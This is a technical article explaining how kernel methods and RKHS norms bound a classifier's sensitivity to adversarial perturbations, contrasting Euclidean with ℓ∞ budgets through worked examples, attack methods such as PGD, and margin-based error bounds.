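# Kernel methods for adversarial robustness under ℓ∞ instead of Euclidean perturbations

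## What are kernels, norms and adversarial perturbations?

Kernel methods are machine-learning techniques that make predictions by comparing a new input with stored examples using a similarity function, called the kernel. Each kernel defines an RKHS norm, which measures how complicated a learned function is. For suitable kernels, a small RKHS norm limits how quickly the function's output can change as the input changes. This property is attractive for defending against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a model err. The standard argument measures the size of a perturbation by its Euclidean length, but many attacks may change every coordinate of the input as long as the largest absolute change, called the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, stays within a fixed limit.

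In *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2019) derived training penalties from the RKHS norm for Euclidean perturbations and called their versions for ℓ∞ perturbations "heuristic alternatives". This left open how much of the Euclidean argument holds for ℓ∞ perturbations, and later researchers have studied the question by deriving bounds for kernel machines under ℓ∞ attacks or training them against such attacks directly.

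### Perturbations, threat models and budgets

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, which the classifier receives as a vector x of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w contains a weight for each pixel and b is a constant, and the sign of the score determines which digit it predicts. It made errors on 1.6% of the images. Goodfellow and colleagues then shifted each pixel up or down by 0.25, in a pattern they computed from the weights, and the error rate rose to 99%. People can still read the altered digits easily, because an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink.

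The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x, so the classifier receives x + δ. The threat model is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. In most of this literature, it is a ball containing every δ whose norm is at most a budget ε. The altered image usually must also be valid, with every pixel between 0 and 1. In the example, the norm is ℓ∞ and the budget is 0.25.

Goodfellow and colleagues motivate such a budget by the precision of the data. Digital images often store a pixel in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, and a sensible classifier should not react to differences that small. Budgets in multiples of 1/255 have since become customary. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses ℓ∞ budgets from 0.1/255 to 55/255. The 0.25 above is about 64/255, a large budget on that scale.

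Using a norm ball to define the allowed perturbations is a convention that gives a precise mathematical problem, but it is not an especially faithful model of human sight. Rotating a digit by a few degrees barely changes how it looks, yet it changes many pixels a lot, so the perturbation is large under any of the norms below. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the ℓ∞ ball to approximate perceptual similarity and left richer notions to future research.

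### Three norms and the linear model

For a vector v with coordinates v₁, …, v_d, the three norms that matter here are:

- the ℓ1 norm, ‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + … + |v_d|, the sum of absolute coordinates;
- the ℓ2 or Euclidean norm, ‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + … + v_d²);
- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖v‖∞ = max |vᵢ|, the largest absolute coordinate.

The vector (3, −4) has ℓ1 norm 7, ℓ2 norm 5 and ℓ∞ norm 4.

Now take a linear model with score w·x and ask how far an attacker can push it. The score of x + δ is w·x + w·δ, so the change is w·δ whatever the image was. Suppose first that the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget, meaning |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate. Each term wᵢδᵢ is then at most ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker reaches that maximum in all coordinates at once by setting δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ). Adding up the terms gives

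max w·δ over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε = ε‖w‖₁.

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget has to divide a fixed length among the coordinates. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality w·δ is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points along w, so the best choice is δ = εw/‖w‖₂ and

max w·δ over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε = ε‖w‖₂.

For a linear score w·x with w = (3, −4), the ℓ∞ perturbation of size at most ε that raises the score most is ε(1, −1), which raises it by 7ε. Under the same limit on the ℓ2 norm, the largest increase is 5ε, from the perturbation ε(0.6, −0.8).

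Both results are examples of duality. The dual of a norm assigns to w the largest value of w·u over all u whose original norm is at most 1. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. In general, ℓp and ℓq are dual when 1/p + 1/q = 1. How much an attacker can change a linear model's output therefore depends on the size of the model's weights, measured in the dual of the norm that limits the attacker.

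This explains why the error rate rises from 1.6% to 99%. Let y be +1 for one digit and −1 for the other, so that y(w·x + b) is positive exactly when the classifier is right. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower that quantity by at most ε‖w‖₁, so the classifier withstands every allowed perturbation of x if and only if y(w·x + b) > ε‖w‖₁. If the 784 weights have average absolute size m, the attacker can lower it by 784εm, or 196m when ε = 0.25. Few images have a score, w·x + b, that far from zero. Random noise of the same size does much less harm because its contributions have random signs and tend to cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the expected dot product of zero-mean noise with any fixed vector is zero.

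### Kernels and kernel machines

A linear classifier can separate two classes only with a flat boundary. Kernel methods get curved boundaries by first sending each input x to a feature vector Φ(x), in a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, and then working linearly in that space. Nobody has to compute Φ. The algorithms need only inner products between feature vectors, and the kernel supplies these:

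K(x, z) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(z)⟩.

A symmetric function K has a feature map of this kind exactly when it is positive definite, which means that for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j is nonnegative.

Every kernel defines a space of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. Each function f in that space is a vector with length ‖f‖, the RKHS norm, and its value at an input x is the inner product f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩, where Φ(x) is the vector that represents x in the space. For the linear kernel K(x, z) = x·z, the simplest case, Φ(x) is x, f is the weight vector w, and the RKHS norm is ‖w‖₂. Bietti and colleagues note that the kernel approach then reduces to ordinary ℓ2 regularisation. This norm determines how much an ℓ2 attack of a given size can change the model's output, but for an ℓ∞ attack the change depends on ‖w‖₁.

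A kernel machine is a predictor of the form

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ),

where x₁, …, xₙ are the training inputs and the αᵢ are numbers that training determines. For the digit task, f(x) is a weighted sum of the similarities between a new image and each 3 and 7 in the training set. Its squared RKHS norm is the sum of αᵢαⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of training images, which anyone can calculate. The restriction to this form costs nothing in ordinary training: the representer theorem states that if one minimises a loss that depends on f only through its values at the training points, plus an increasing function of the RKHS norm, the solution is a kernel machine.

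What varies from one kernel machine to another is mostly the loss and the kernel. The square loss gives kernel ridge regression, which amounts to solving one system of linear equations for the αᵢ. The hinge loss gives the kernel support vector machine, and the logistic loss gives kernel logistic regression. As for kernels, two recur throughout the robustness literature:

- the Gaussian kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖₂²/(2σ²));
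- the Laplacian kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖₂/σ).

The length scale σ sets how fast similarity decays with distance. Both kernels equal 1 when x = z, but the Laplacian falls faster near this peak because it comes to a point there, while the Gaussian is flat. With σ = 1, two inputs at distance 0.1 have Gaussian similarity 0.995 and Laplacian similarity 0.905. Both kernels normally use Euclidean distance, as here, so the similarity between x and a perturbed copy of x depends only on the perturbation's Euclidean length, not on which pixels it changes.

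Yadav and colleagues stress that a kernel machine's prediction is linear in the coefficients αᵢ but not in the input x. The formulas ε‖w‖₁ and ε‖w‖₂ therefore no longer give the exact worst case. They hold approximately for small budgets, with the gradient ∇f(x) in place of w. For larger budgets, the attacker has to search for the worst-case perturbation.

### Searching for the worst perturbation

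The usual search for an adversarial perturbation starts from g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is easy to compute for a Gaussian kernel machine, since ∇f(x) is the sum of αᵢK(x, xᵢ)(xᵢ − x)/σ². The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, δ = ε·sign(g). For logistic regression, this step is exactly the worst perturbation. For a curved model it is a guess, and may be a poor one if the gradient at x poorly predicts the loss further out.

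Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes repeated smaller steps and recomputes the gradient g each time. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) points out that "descent" is a misnomer, since the attack increases the loss. Each round consists of a step and a projection, and both depend on the norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker adds η·sign(g) to δ, where η is the step size, and then clips every coordinate of δ to the interval from −ε to ε. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker adds ηg/‖g‖₂, a step of length η along the gradient, and then shrinks δ back to length ε if it is longer than that. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) writes this projection as multiplication by min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂). The two steps have the same form as the optimal attacks on a linear model, with g in place of w.

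Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training loop. It minimises the average of the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause on each training image, instead of the average loss on the original images. Lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, break the procedure into steps: draw a batch of examples, find a bad perturbation for each one with the current model held fixed, and update the model on the perturbed examples. Logistic regression needs no search, because the worst ℓ∞ perturbation subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from y(w·x + b), and one can write that term into the loss. The term acts somewhat like an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, but unlike a separate penalty, its effect fades once the classifier is confidently right about an example.

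### Robust accuracy and gradient masking

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. An attack estimates this share by trying only some of those perturbations, so it can miss ones that cause errors. The estimate is therefore an upper bound, and a better attack can only lower it.

Mądry and colleagues give a clear example, on all ten MNIST digits with a convolutional network and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. After ordinary training the network had 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under the fast gradient sign method. After adversarial training it had 98.8% on clean images, and its robust accuracy depended on who was asking, so to speak:

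| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts | 89.3% |

The network is the same in every row. Some models need far more iterations than this. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a strong PGD attack may need thousands of iterations to give an accurate estimate. Yadav and colleagues run both a 100-step PGD attack and a variant that adapts its step size, and report the lower of the two accuracies.

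More steps do not help when a model's gradients carry little information. This condition is called gradient masking, and it makes gradient attacks fail, so the model looks more robust than it is. Multiplying the digit classifier's w and b by a million is enough to cause it. Every decision stays the same, and so does every perturbation that fools the classifier, but the logistic loss on a correctly classified image becomes so close to zero that a computer rounds it and its gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and stays where it started. An attacker can avoid this problem by attacking the raw score instead of the loss, but in a more complicated model the cause may be much harder to spot.

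One common check for misleading gradients is an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients. Yadav and colleagues use a method called SPSA, which randomly shifts each pixel up or down by a small amount, compares the loss with the loss after the opposite shift, and averages many such comparisons to estimate the gradient. If SPSA fools a model more often than PGD does, the model's gradients were misleading. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the gradients are reliable, because some failures defeat both attacks. On the rescaled digit classifier, for example, both of the losses that SPSA compares would be zero.

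## How does the RKHS norm protect a model against Euclidean perturbations?

When an attacker changes an input x to x + δ, the output of an RKHS function f changes by f(x + δ) − f(x). Both values are inner products with f, so the change is one too:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)⟩.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limited the ℓ2 attack on a linear model to ε‖w‖₂, now gives

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖.

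The model's output changes by at most its RKHS norm times the distance that the input moves in feature space. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describes this as a folklore result. It holds for any kernel on any set of inputs because it does not involve distances between the inputs themselves. On its own, therefore, it does not limit how much a small change to the pixels can alter the output. That also depends on how far the change moves the feature vector.

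A feature map is non-expansive if it never increases the distance between two inputs, so that ‖Φ(x) − Φ(z)‖ ≤ ‖x − z‖₂ for all x and z. With such a map,

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖δ‖₂.

The Lipschitz constant of f is the largest ratio of output change to input change, with input change measured here in ℓ2. By the inequality, this constant is at most ‖f‖, so a classifier that predicts the sign of f(x) keeps its prediction under every perturbation with ℓ2 norm less than |f(x)|/‖f‖. Unlike robust accuracy measured with PGD, this guarantee does not depend on the strength of the attack. For the linear kernel, this radius is exact because |w·x|/‖w‖₂ is the distance from x to the decision boundary.

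### The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels

The kernel itself gives the distance in feature space. Expanding the square,

‖Φ(x) − Φ(z)‖² = K(x, x) + K(z, z) − 2K(x, z),

which is 2 − 2K(x, z) for the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels, since both equal 1 when the inputs coincide. Let r = ‖x − z‖₂. For the Gaussian kernel the squared distance is 2 − 2exp(−r²/(2σ²)). Because eᵘ ≥ 1 + u for every u, this is at most r²/σ², an argument that Bietti and Mairal (2017) give in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*. The feature vector thus moves at most r/σ. The map is non-expansive when σ ≥ 1, and for any σ the Lipschitz constant of f is at most ‖f‖/σ.

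For the Laplacian kernel the squared distance is 2 − 2exp(−r/σ), and the same inequality bounds it by 2r/σ. The distance itself is then at most √(2r/σ), which shrinks much more slowly than r. With σ = 1 the exact distances are:

| Input distance r | Gaussian feature distance | Laplacian feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.141 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.436 |
| 1 | 0.887 | 1.124 |
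| 3 | 1.406 | 1.379 |

Shrinking a perturbation of length 0.1 by a factor of 100 shrinks the Gaussian distance by a factor of 100, but the Laplacian distance by a factor of only about 10. As the perturbation length r grows, both distances level off at √2, so a function f in either RKHS can change by at most √2‖f‖, however large the perturbation.

The square root cannot be removed from the bound for the Laplacian kernel. For any two distinct inputs x and z, the function Φ(x) − Φ(z), divided by its own RKHS norm, has norm 1, and its values at x and z differ by exactly the feature distance. Under the Laplacian kernel, this function changes by 0.141 between inputs 0.01 apart, an average slope of 14, and the slope grows without limit as the inputs approach each other. So no fixed multiple of ‖f‖ can serve as a Lipschitz constant for every function in the Laplacian RKHS. Fiedler proves a general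 square-root bound. If the kernel's values change at a rate of at most L, then f changes by at most ‖f‖√(2Lr) over a distance r.

The cause is the Laplacian kernel's sharp point at r = 0. The Laplacian and Gaussian kernels both belong to the Matérn family, in which a parameter ν sets the smoothness. Setting ν = 1/2 gives the Laplacian, and the limit ν → ∞ gives the Gaussian. At ν = 3/2 the kernel no longer has this sharp point, and the feature distance is at most √3·r/σ.

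The neural tangent kernel, which describes how an extremely wide neural network learns, has a similar problem. In *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, Bietti and Mairal (2019) proved that, for two-layer networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, this kernel's RKHS also contains functions of norm 1 with arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants. They derived a bound containing a square root instead. The problems are similar because, for inputs on a sphere, the RKHS of this kernel contains the same functions as the Laplacian one, as Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*. *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for deep networks.

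A model with a weaker guarantee can be just as robust. Suppose a and b are two training inputs at distance 2, and consider the kernel machine f(x) = K(x, a) − K(x, b) with σ = 1. The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels agree at this distance, with K(a, b) = e⁻² ≈ 0.135, so both give f(a) = 0.865 and ‖f‖ = 1.315. The two machines also make identical decisions. Each switches its prediction halfway between a and b, so an attacker who starts at a needs a perturbation of length 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the feature vector must move at least 0.865/1.315 = 0.658 before the prediction can change. This guarantees robustness up to a perturbation of length 0.70 with the Gaussian kernel but only 0.24 with the Laplacian. Consistent with this, Yadav and colleagues found Laplacian kernel machines fairly robust under attack in experiments, but offered no theoretical guarantee.

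The RKHS norm tends to overestimate how steep a function is, even for smooth kernels. *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (2020) compares it with an estimate based on gradients at randomly sampled inputs, computed as the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. The eigenvalue was significantly closer to the true Lipschitz constant, although the gap narrowed as σ grew. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) bounds a kernel machine's gradient within a ball around each input instead of using a single constant for all inputs. It derives this bound for the ℓ2 norm and leaves other norms to future work.

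Many kernels have no known explicit Lipschitz constant for their feature map. *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (2026) derives one for kernels that correspond to infinitely wide two-layer networks with random Gaussian weights. The constant is the maximum of a two-dimensional integral, and it has an explicit form for the Gaussian kernel and for random ReLU networks.

### Convolutional networks as members of an RKHS

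A convolutional network processes an image in layers, each applying the same small filters at every position. Bietti and colleagues extended the norm argument to such networks by treating a trained network as a function in an RKHS. They used the kernel that Bietti and Mairal constructed in 2017, whose feature map also has layers. Each layer cuts its input into small overlapping patches, sends every patch through a kernel feature map, and averages neighbouring results.

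The whole map is non-expansive because each of its steps is. Extracting patches preserves lengths (after suitable scaling) and averaging cannot increase distances, so only the patch kernel remains to be checked. It has the form K(z, z′) = ‖z‖‖z′‖κ(u), where u is the cosine of the angle between the patches z and z′, and κ is a power series with nonnegative coefficients, κ(1) = 1 and κ′(1) = 1. Since κ is never steeper than it is at 1, κ(u) ≥ u, and hence K(z, z′) ≥ z·z′. The squared feature distance ‖z‖² + ‖z′‖² − 2K(z, z′) is therefore at most ‖z − z′‖₂².

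The RKHS of this kernel contains convolutional networks only if their activations are sufficiently smooth. ReLU is not smooth enough because it has a corner at zero. For a given ReLU network, the RKHS instead contains a network with the same architecture and filters but a smoothed ReLU. Bietti and colleagues write f for both networks and hope that penalties derived for the smooth network will work on the original.

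A second difficulty is that the norm of a network, unlike that of a kernel machine, is unknown, because evaluating this kernel is intractable. Bietti and colleagues replace the norm in the training objective with quantities they can compute, some smaller than the norm and others larger.

### Lower bounds on the norm

The norm ‖f‖ is the largest value of ⟨f, u⟩ over all vectors u in the RKHS of length at most 1. Searching only some of these vectors can only give a smaller value. Non-expansiveness supplies vectors for which the inner product is easy to compute: if ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1, then Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x) has length at most 1, and its inner product with f is f(x + δ) − f(x). Therefore

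‖f‖ ≥ ‖f‖_δ, where ‖f‖_δ is the maximum of f(x + δ) − f(x) over all x and all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1.

The published inequality mistakenly squares ‖f‖_δ. The square belongs in the adversarial perturbation penalty, which adds a multiple of ‖f‖_δ² to the training loss. Searching every possible image is infeasible, so Bietti and colleagues search around the examples in each mini-batch, the small sample used for one training update. They use five steps of projected gradient ascent to find a perturbation for each example, and only the example with the largest change in f enters the penalty. Because the penalty measures the change in f, it also works on unlabelled images, unlike adversarial training, which needs labels to maximise the loss.

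The gradient penalty instead uses ‖∇f(x)‖₂, the steepest slope of f at x. When f is differentiable on the whole input space, the maximum of ‖∇f(x)‖₂ over all x is the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of f, which is at most ‖f‖. This maximum, computed exactly, would also equal ‖f‖_δ, because the feature map scales with its input. That gives f(tx) = t·f(x) for positive t, so rescaling any pair of inputs to distance 1 leaves the slope between them unchanged. The penalties differ on a mini-batch because the gradient gives the slope only at each example, whereas a search over perturbations can find a steep region nearby. The gradient penalty has a closed-form expression, which may make it easier to optimise.

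The RKHS norm also bounds the loss in adversarial training under an ℓ2 budget, which Bietti and colleagues call robust optimisation. The hinge and logistic losses change by at most as much as the score does, so the worst loss within a budget ε is at most the ordinary loss plus ε‖f‖. The adversarial objective is therefore a lower bound on the objective with penalty ε‖f‖. The gap between them varies by example. If an attacker could move the feature vector directly, the hinge loss of a misclassified example would rise by the full ε‖f‖, but the loss of an example classified correctly by a wide margin might not rise at all, much as the ℓ1 term shrinks in logistic regression.

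In practice, all of these methods measure f only near the data, so they can miss steep changes elsewhere. For example, suppose the training inputs are −1 and 1, and f equals −1 up to x = −0.01, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0.01, and stays there. The gradient is zero at both training inputs, and perturbing either by up to 0.9 doesn't change f, yet the slope between −0.01 and 0.01 is 100. A test input at 0.02 is classified correctly with the same margin as the training input at 1, but a perturbation slightly longer than 0.02 can flip its prediction. More varied training data would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

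### An upper bound from the layers

The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a linear map W is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Bietti and Mairal proved in the 2017 paper an upper bound on the RKHS norm of a network that increases with the norm of each layer. In the simplest case, with linear kernels and no activations, the bound is the product of the norm of the final layer, the spectral norms of the middle layers, and the Frobenius norm of the first layer, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

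Bietti and colleagues use spectral norms throughout. One of their methods adds a multiple of the sum of ‖W‖² over the layers to the training loss. Another keeps every ‖W‖ below a limit τ. After each gradient step, it computes the singular values of W, the factors by which W stretches along a set of perpendicular directions, and lowers any value above τ to τ. The training loss hardly improved when they applied the limit in full from the start, so they begin with a limit of about 2τ and tighten it exponentially.

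A small upper bound limits f everywhere, even far from any training example. The argument also holds when the smooth activation is replaced with the actual one, ReLU. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the product of the layers' spectral norms bounds the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of an ordinary ReLU network without any kernel, provided that the pooling steps are non-expansive. That product must use the norms of the complete convolutions. Bietti and colleagues instead use the norm of each layer's filter matrix, which is easier to compute, so their product is more an indicator of the upper bound than a certificate.

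The product of the layers' spectral norms can overestimate a network's sensitivity because it combines the worst cases of all the layers, even if they can't occur together. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every input unchanged, but the product of their spectral norms is 100. A penalty on that product can therefore restrict a network that isn't sensitive, and do little to reduce another network's sensitivity in particular directions. In experiments by Bietti and colleagues, spectral-norm methods alone did not produce robust networks, but adding one to adversarial training helped.

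They also found that strengthening adversarial training decreased the lower bound ‖f‖_δ, measured on training examples, but increased the upper bound, the product of spectral norms. They interpret this to mean that such networks are stable near the training data but may have a large RKHS norm overall. That is plausible, but a rising upper bound does not prove that the norm rises. With the separate penalties on ‖f‖_δ and the gradient, the two bounds stayed closer together.

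### From training margins to errors under attack

So far the norm has protected individual inputs. To bound the error rate on new data, Bietti and colleagues combined the Lipschitz argument with a standard result from learning theory. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let err(f, ε) be the probability that a random example (x, y) has a perturbation with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and y·f(x + δ) < 0. The margin of an example is y·f(x). Write L(m) for the share of the n training examples whose margin is below m. Their Proposition 1 states that, with high probability over the choice of training set, every f in the RKHS and every γ > 0 satisfy

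err(f, ε) ≤ L(γ + 2ε‖f‖) + Õ(‖f‖B/(γ√n)).

Here B² is the average of K(xᵢ, xᵢ) over the training inputs, which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel, and Õ hides constants and logarithmic terms. With ε = 0 this is the usual margin bound for kernel methods. An attacker raises the margin required of training examples by 2ε‖f‖. For example, if ‖f‖ = 2, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A larger γ shrinks the last term but counts more training examples as failures.

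The proof has four steps:

1. Fix a limit λ and consider only functions with ‖f‖ ≤ λ. A perturbation of length at most ε changes f by at most λε, so it can cause an error only if y·f(x) < λε. The adversarial error is therefore at most the probability of a margin below λε. This is the only step that uses the Euclidean budget.
2. Replace the sharp cutoff at λε with a ramp that equals 1 for margins up to λε and falls linearly to 0 at λε + γ. The expected value of the ramp is at least the probability from step 1, and its average over the training set is at most L(λε + γ).
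3. Bound the difference between the expected value and the training average. It depends on the Rademacher complexity of the functions, which measures how well they can fit random labels and is at most λB/√n here. The ramp has slope 1/γ, which gives the term λB/(γ√n), and a small extra term accounts for the chance of an unlucky training set.
4. Remove the need to choose λ and γ in advance. Apply the result to every power of 2 at once, dividing the allowed probability of failure among them, and then round ‖f‖ up to the next power of 2.

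The factor 2 in 2ε‖f‖ comes from rounding the norm up to a power of 2, which can almost double it. A finer grid would bring the factor closer to 1. If the norm limit λ is fixed beforehand, the shift is only λε.

Shrinking the norm by rescaling the model does not improve the bound. Dividing f by 10 divides its norm and all its margins by 10, and if γ is also divided by 10, the right-hand side is unchanged apart from logarithmic terms. The important quantity is the normalised margin y·f(x)/‖f‖, which for a correctly classified input equals the guaranteed distance |f(x)|/‖f‖ given earlier. With a very large training set, the bound is roughly the share of training examples whose normalised margin is below 2ε.

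For a kernel machine, that share is easy to calculate. For a network, replacing ‖f‖ with an upper bound keeps the inequality valid for the smoothed network, but the result may be too loose to be useful. Bietti and colleagues instead plot normalised margins with ‖f‖_δ in place of ‖f‖. Because ‖f‖_δ may be much smaller than the norm, the plots can help compare regularisation strengths but do not certify an error rate.

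## What changes when every coordinate may move by the same amount?

Under an ℓ∞ budget ε, each coordinate of a perturbation may independently take any value from −ε to ε. The allowed perturbations therefore fill a cube with sides of length 2ε, whereas an ℓ2 budget allows a ball. The two shapes are fairly similar in two or three dimensions but very different in the hundreds or thousands of dimensions of an image. In d dimensions, the centre of each face of the cube is at Euclidean distance ε from the origin, while each corner is at distance √(ε² + … + ε²) = ε√d because every coordinate is at its limit.

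With the common budget ε = 8/255, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball are at Euclidean distance 0.88 from its centre for a 28×28 grey image (d = 784). For a 32×32 colour image, with three numbers per pixel (d = 3072), the distance is 1.74.

### Replacing the cube with a ball

The smallest ball that contains the cube has radius ε√d. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses this ball to extend its Euclidean results to ℓ∞ attacks. This is valid because a model that withstands every perturbation in the ball also withstands those in the cube, but it is a much stronger condition than the threat model requires. For the grey image, the ball includes a perturbation that changes a single pixel by 0.88, almost from black to white, and its volume is about 10²⁴⁵ times that of the cube.

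The largest Euclidean ball inside the cube has radius ε, which is much too small to cover the ℓ∞ attacker's perturbations. If a perturbation in this ball changes all 784 pixels equally, it changes each by less than a third of a grey level, while the ℓ∞ attacker may change each by eight grey levels.

A ball with the same volume as the cube might look like a fair compromise. The cube has volume (2ε)ᵈ and a ball of radius r has volume π^(d/2)·rᵈ/Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ extends the factorial to non-integers. Equating the two and applying Stirling's approximation gives, for large d,

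r ≈ √(2/(πe)) · ε√d ≈ 0.48ε√d,

or about 0.43 for the grey image and 0.84 for the colour one. But this ball and the cube barely overlap. The squared coordinates of a random point in the cube average ε²/3, so its length is close to 0.58ε√d, which puts it outside the ball. The coordinates of a random point in the ball are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 0.49ε. About 4% of them exceed ε in size, or some 31 out of 784, and a single one is enough to put the point outside the cube.

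No single ℓ2 budget is equivalent to an ℓ∞ budget, so researchers who test against both norms pair budgets by convention. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, *S2O* (2026) uses the first two pairs below and *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) uses the third.

| ℓ∞ budget | Distance to the cube's corners | ℓ2 budget |
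|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 1.5 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 1.0 |

The ℓ2 ball contains the ℓ∞ cube only in the first row. There, a model that withstands every allowed ℓ2 perturbation of an image must also withstand every allowed ℓ∞ perturbation. Whether robustness appears to carry over from one norm to the other therefore depends partly on the budgets the experimenter picked.

### Sparse and dense gradients

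The same factor of √d appears in the model's gradient g. For small budgets, an ℓ2 attack changes the score by about ε‖g‖₂ and an ℓ∞ attack by about ε‖g‖₁, as in the linear model. These norms satisfy

‖g‖₂ ≤ ‖g‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖g‖₂.

The left inequality becomes an equality when only one coordinate of g is nonzero, and the right one when all coordinates have the same absolute value. If k coordinates are nonzero and equal in absolute value, ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ is √k, so the square of this ratio is a rough count of the coordinates that matter.

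Dense gradients come close to the upper limit even when their coordinates vary a lot. If the coordinates behave like independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation s, their average absolute value is √(2/π)·s ≈ 0.8s. Then ‖g‖₁ is about 0.8ds and ‖g‖₂ is about s√d, so their ratio is about 0.8√d, which is 22 for the grey image and 44 for the colour one.

Two linear models with the same Euclidean norm can differ greatly in their robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations. Suppose one model uses a single pixel, with w = (1, 0, …, 0), and another uses all pixels equally, with w = (1/√d, …, 1/√d). Both weight vectors have ℓ2 norm 1, so an ℓ2 attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.5 to reduce a score of 0.5 to zero in either model. On the grey image, an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 8/255 can change the first model's score by only 0.03 but the second model's by 0.88, which is 28 times as much and enough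 to flip the prediction.

The ℓ2 norm does limit the effect of *random* ℓ∞ noise. If each coordinate of δ is uniform between −ε and ε, the root-mean-square change in a linear score is ε‖w‖₂/√3, or 0.018 for both models. For spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in pulses, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients* (2024) compares the squared worst-case change with the mean squared random change. To first order, the ratio of the worst-case to the random value is between 3 and 3k, where k is the number of nonzero gradient coordinates. For a Gaussian-like gradient on the grey image, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation changes the score about 39 times as much as typical random noise.

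Controlling the gradient's ℓ2 norm is therefore enough against an ℓ∞ attack only if the gradient is sparse or that norm is very small compared with the score. For a colour image with score 1 and ε = 8/255, the prediction is safe in the linear approximation if the gradient g satisfies ‖g‖₁ < 1/ε, which is about 32. A gradient with one nonzero coordinate can meet this condition with an ℓ2 norm of up to 32, but a Gaussian-like gradient can meet it only with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.72.

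Bietti and colleagues consider sparse gradients a reasonable thing to encourage on images, where a few salient regions should perhaps decide the prediction. But relying on few coordinates has a cost, which Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, worked out in a simple model. One strong feature equals the label y = ±1 with some fixed probability and −y otherwise. In addition there are d weak features, each Gaussian with mean yα/√d and variance 1. Any one of these says almost nothing about the label, but with α = 2 the sign of their sum is right 97.7% of the time. For d = 784, an attacker who wants to reverse the features needs perturbations of these sizes:

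| Features to reverse | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The means of all 784 weak features | 0.14 | 4 | 112 |

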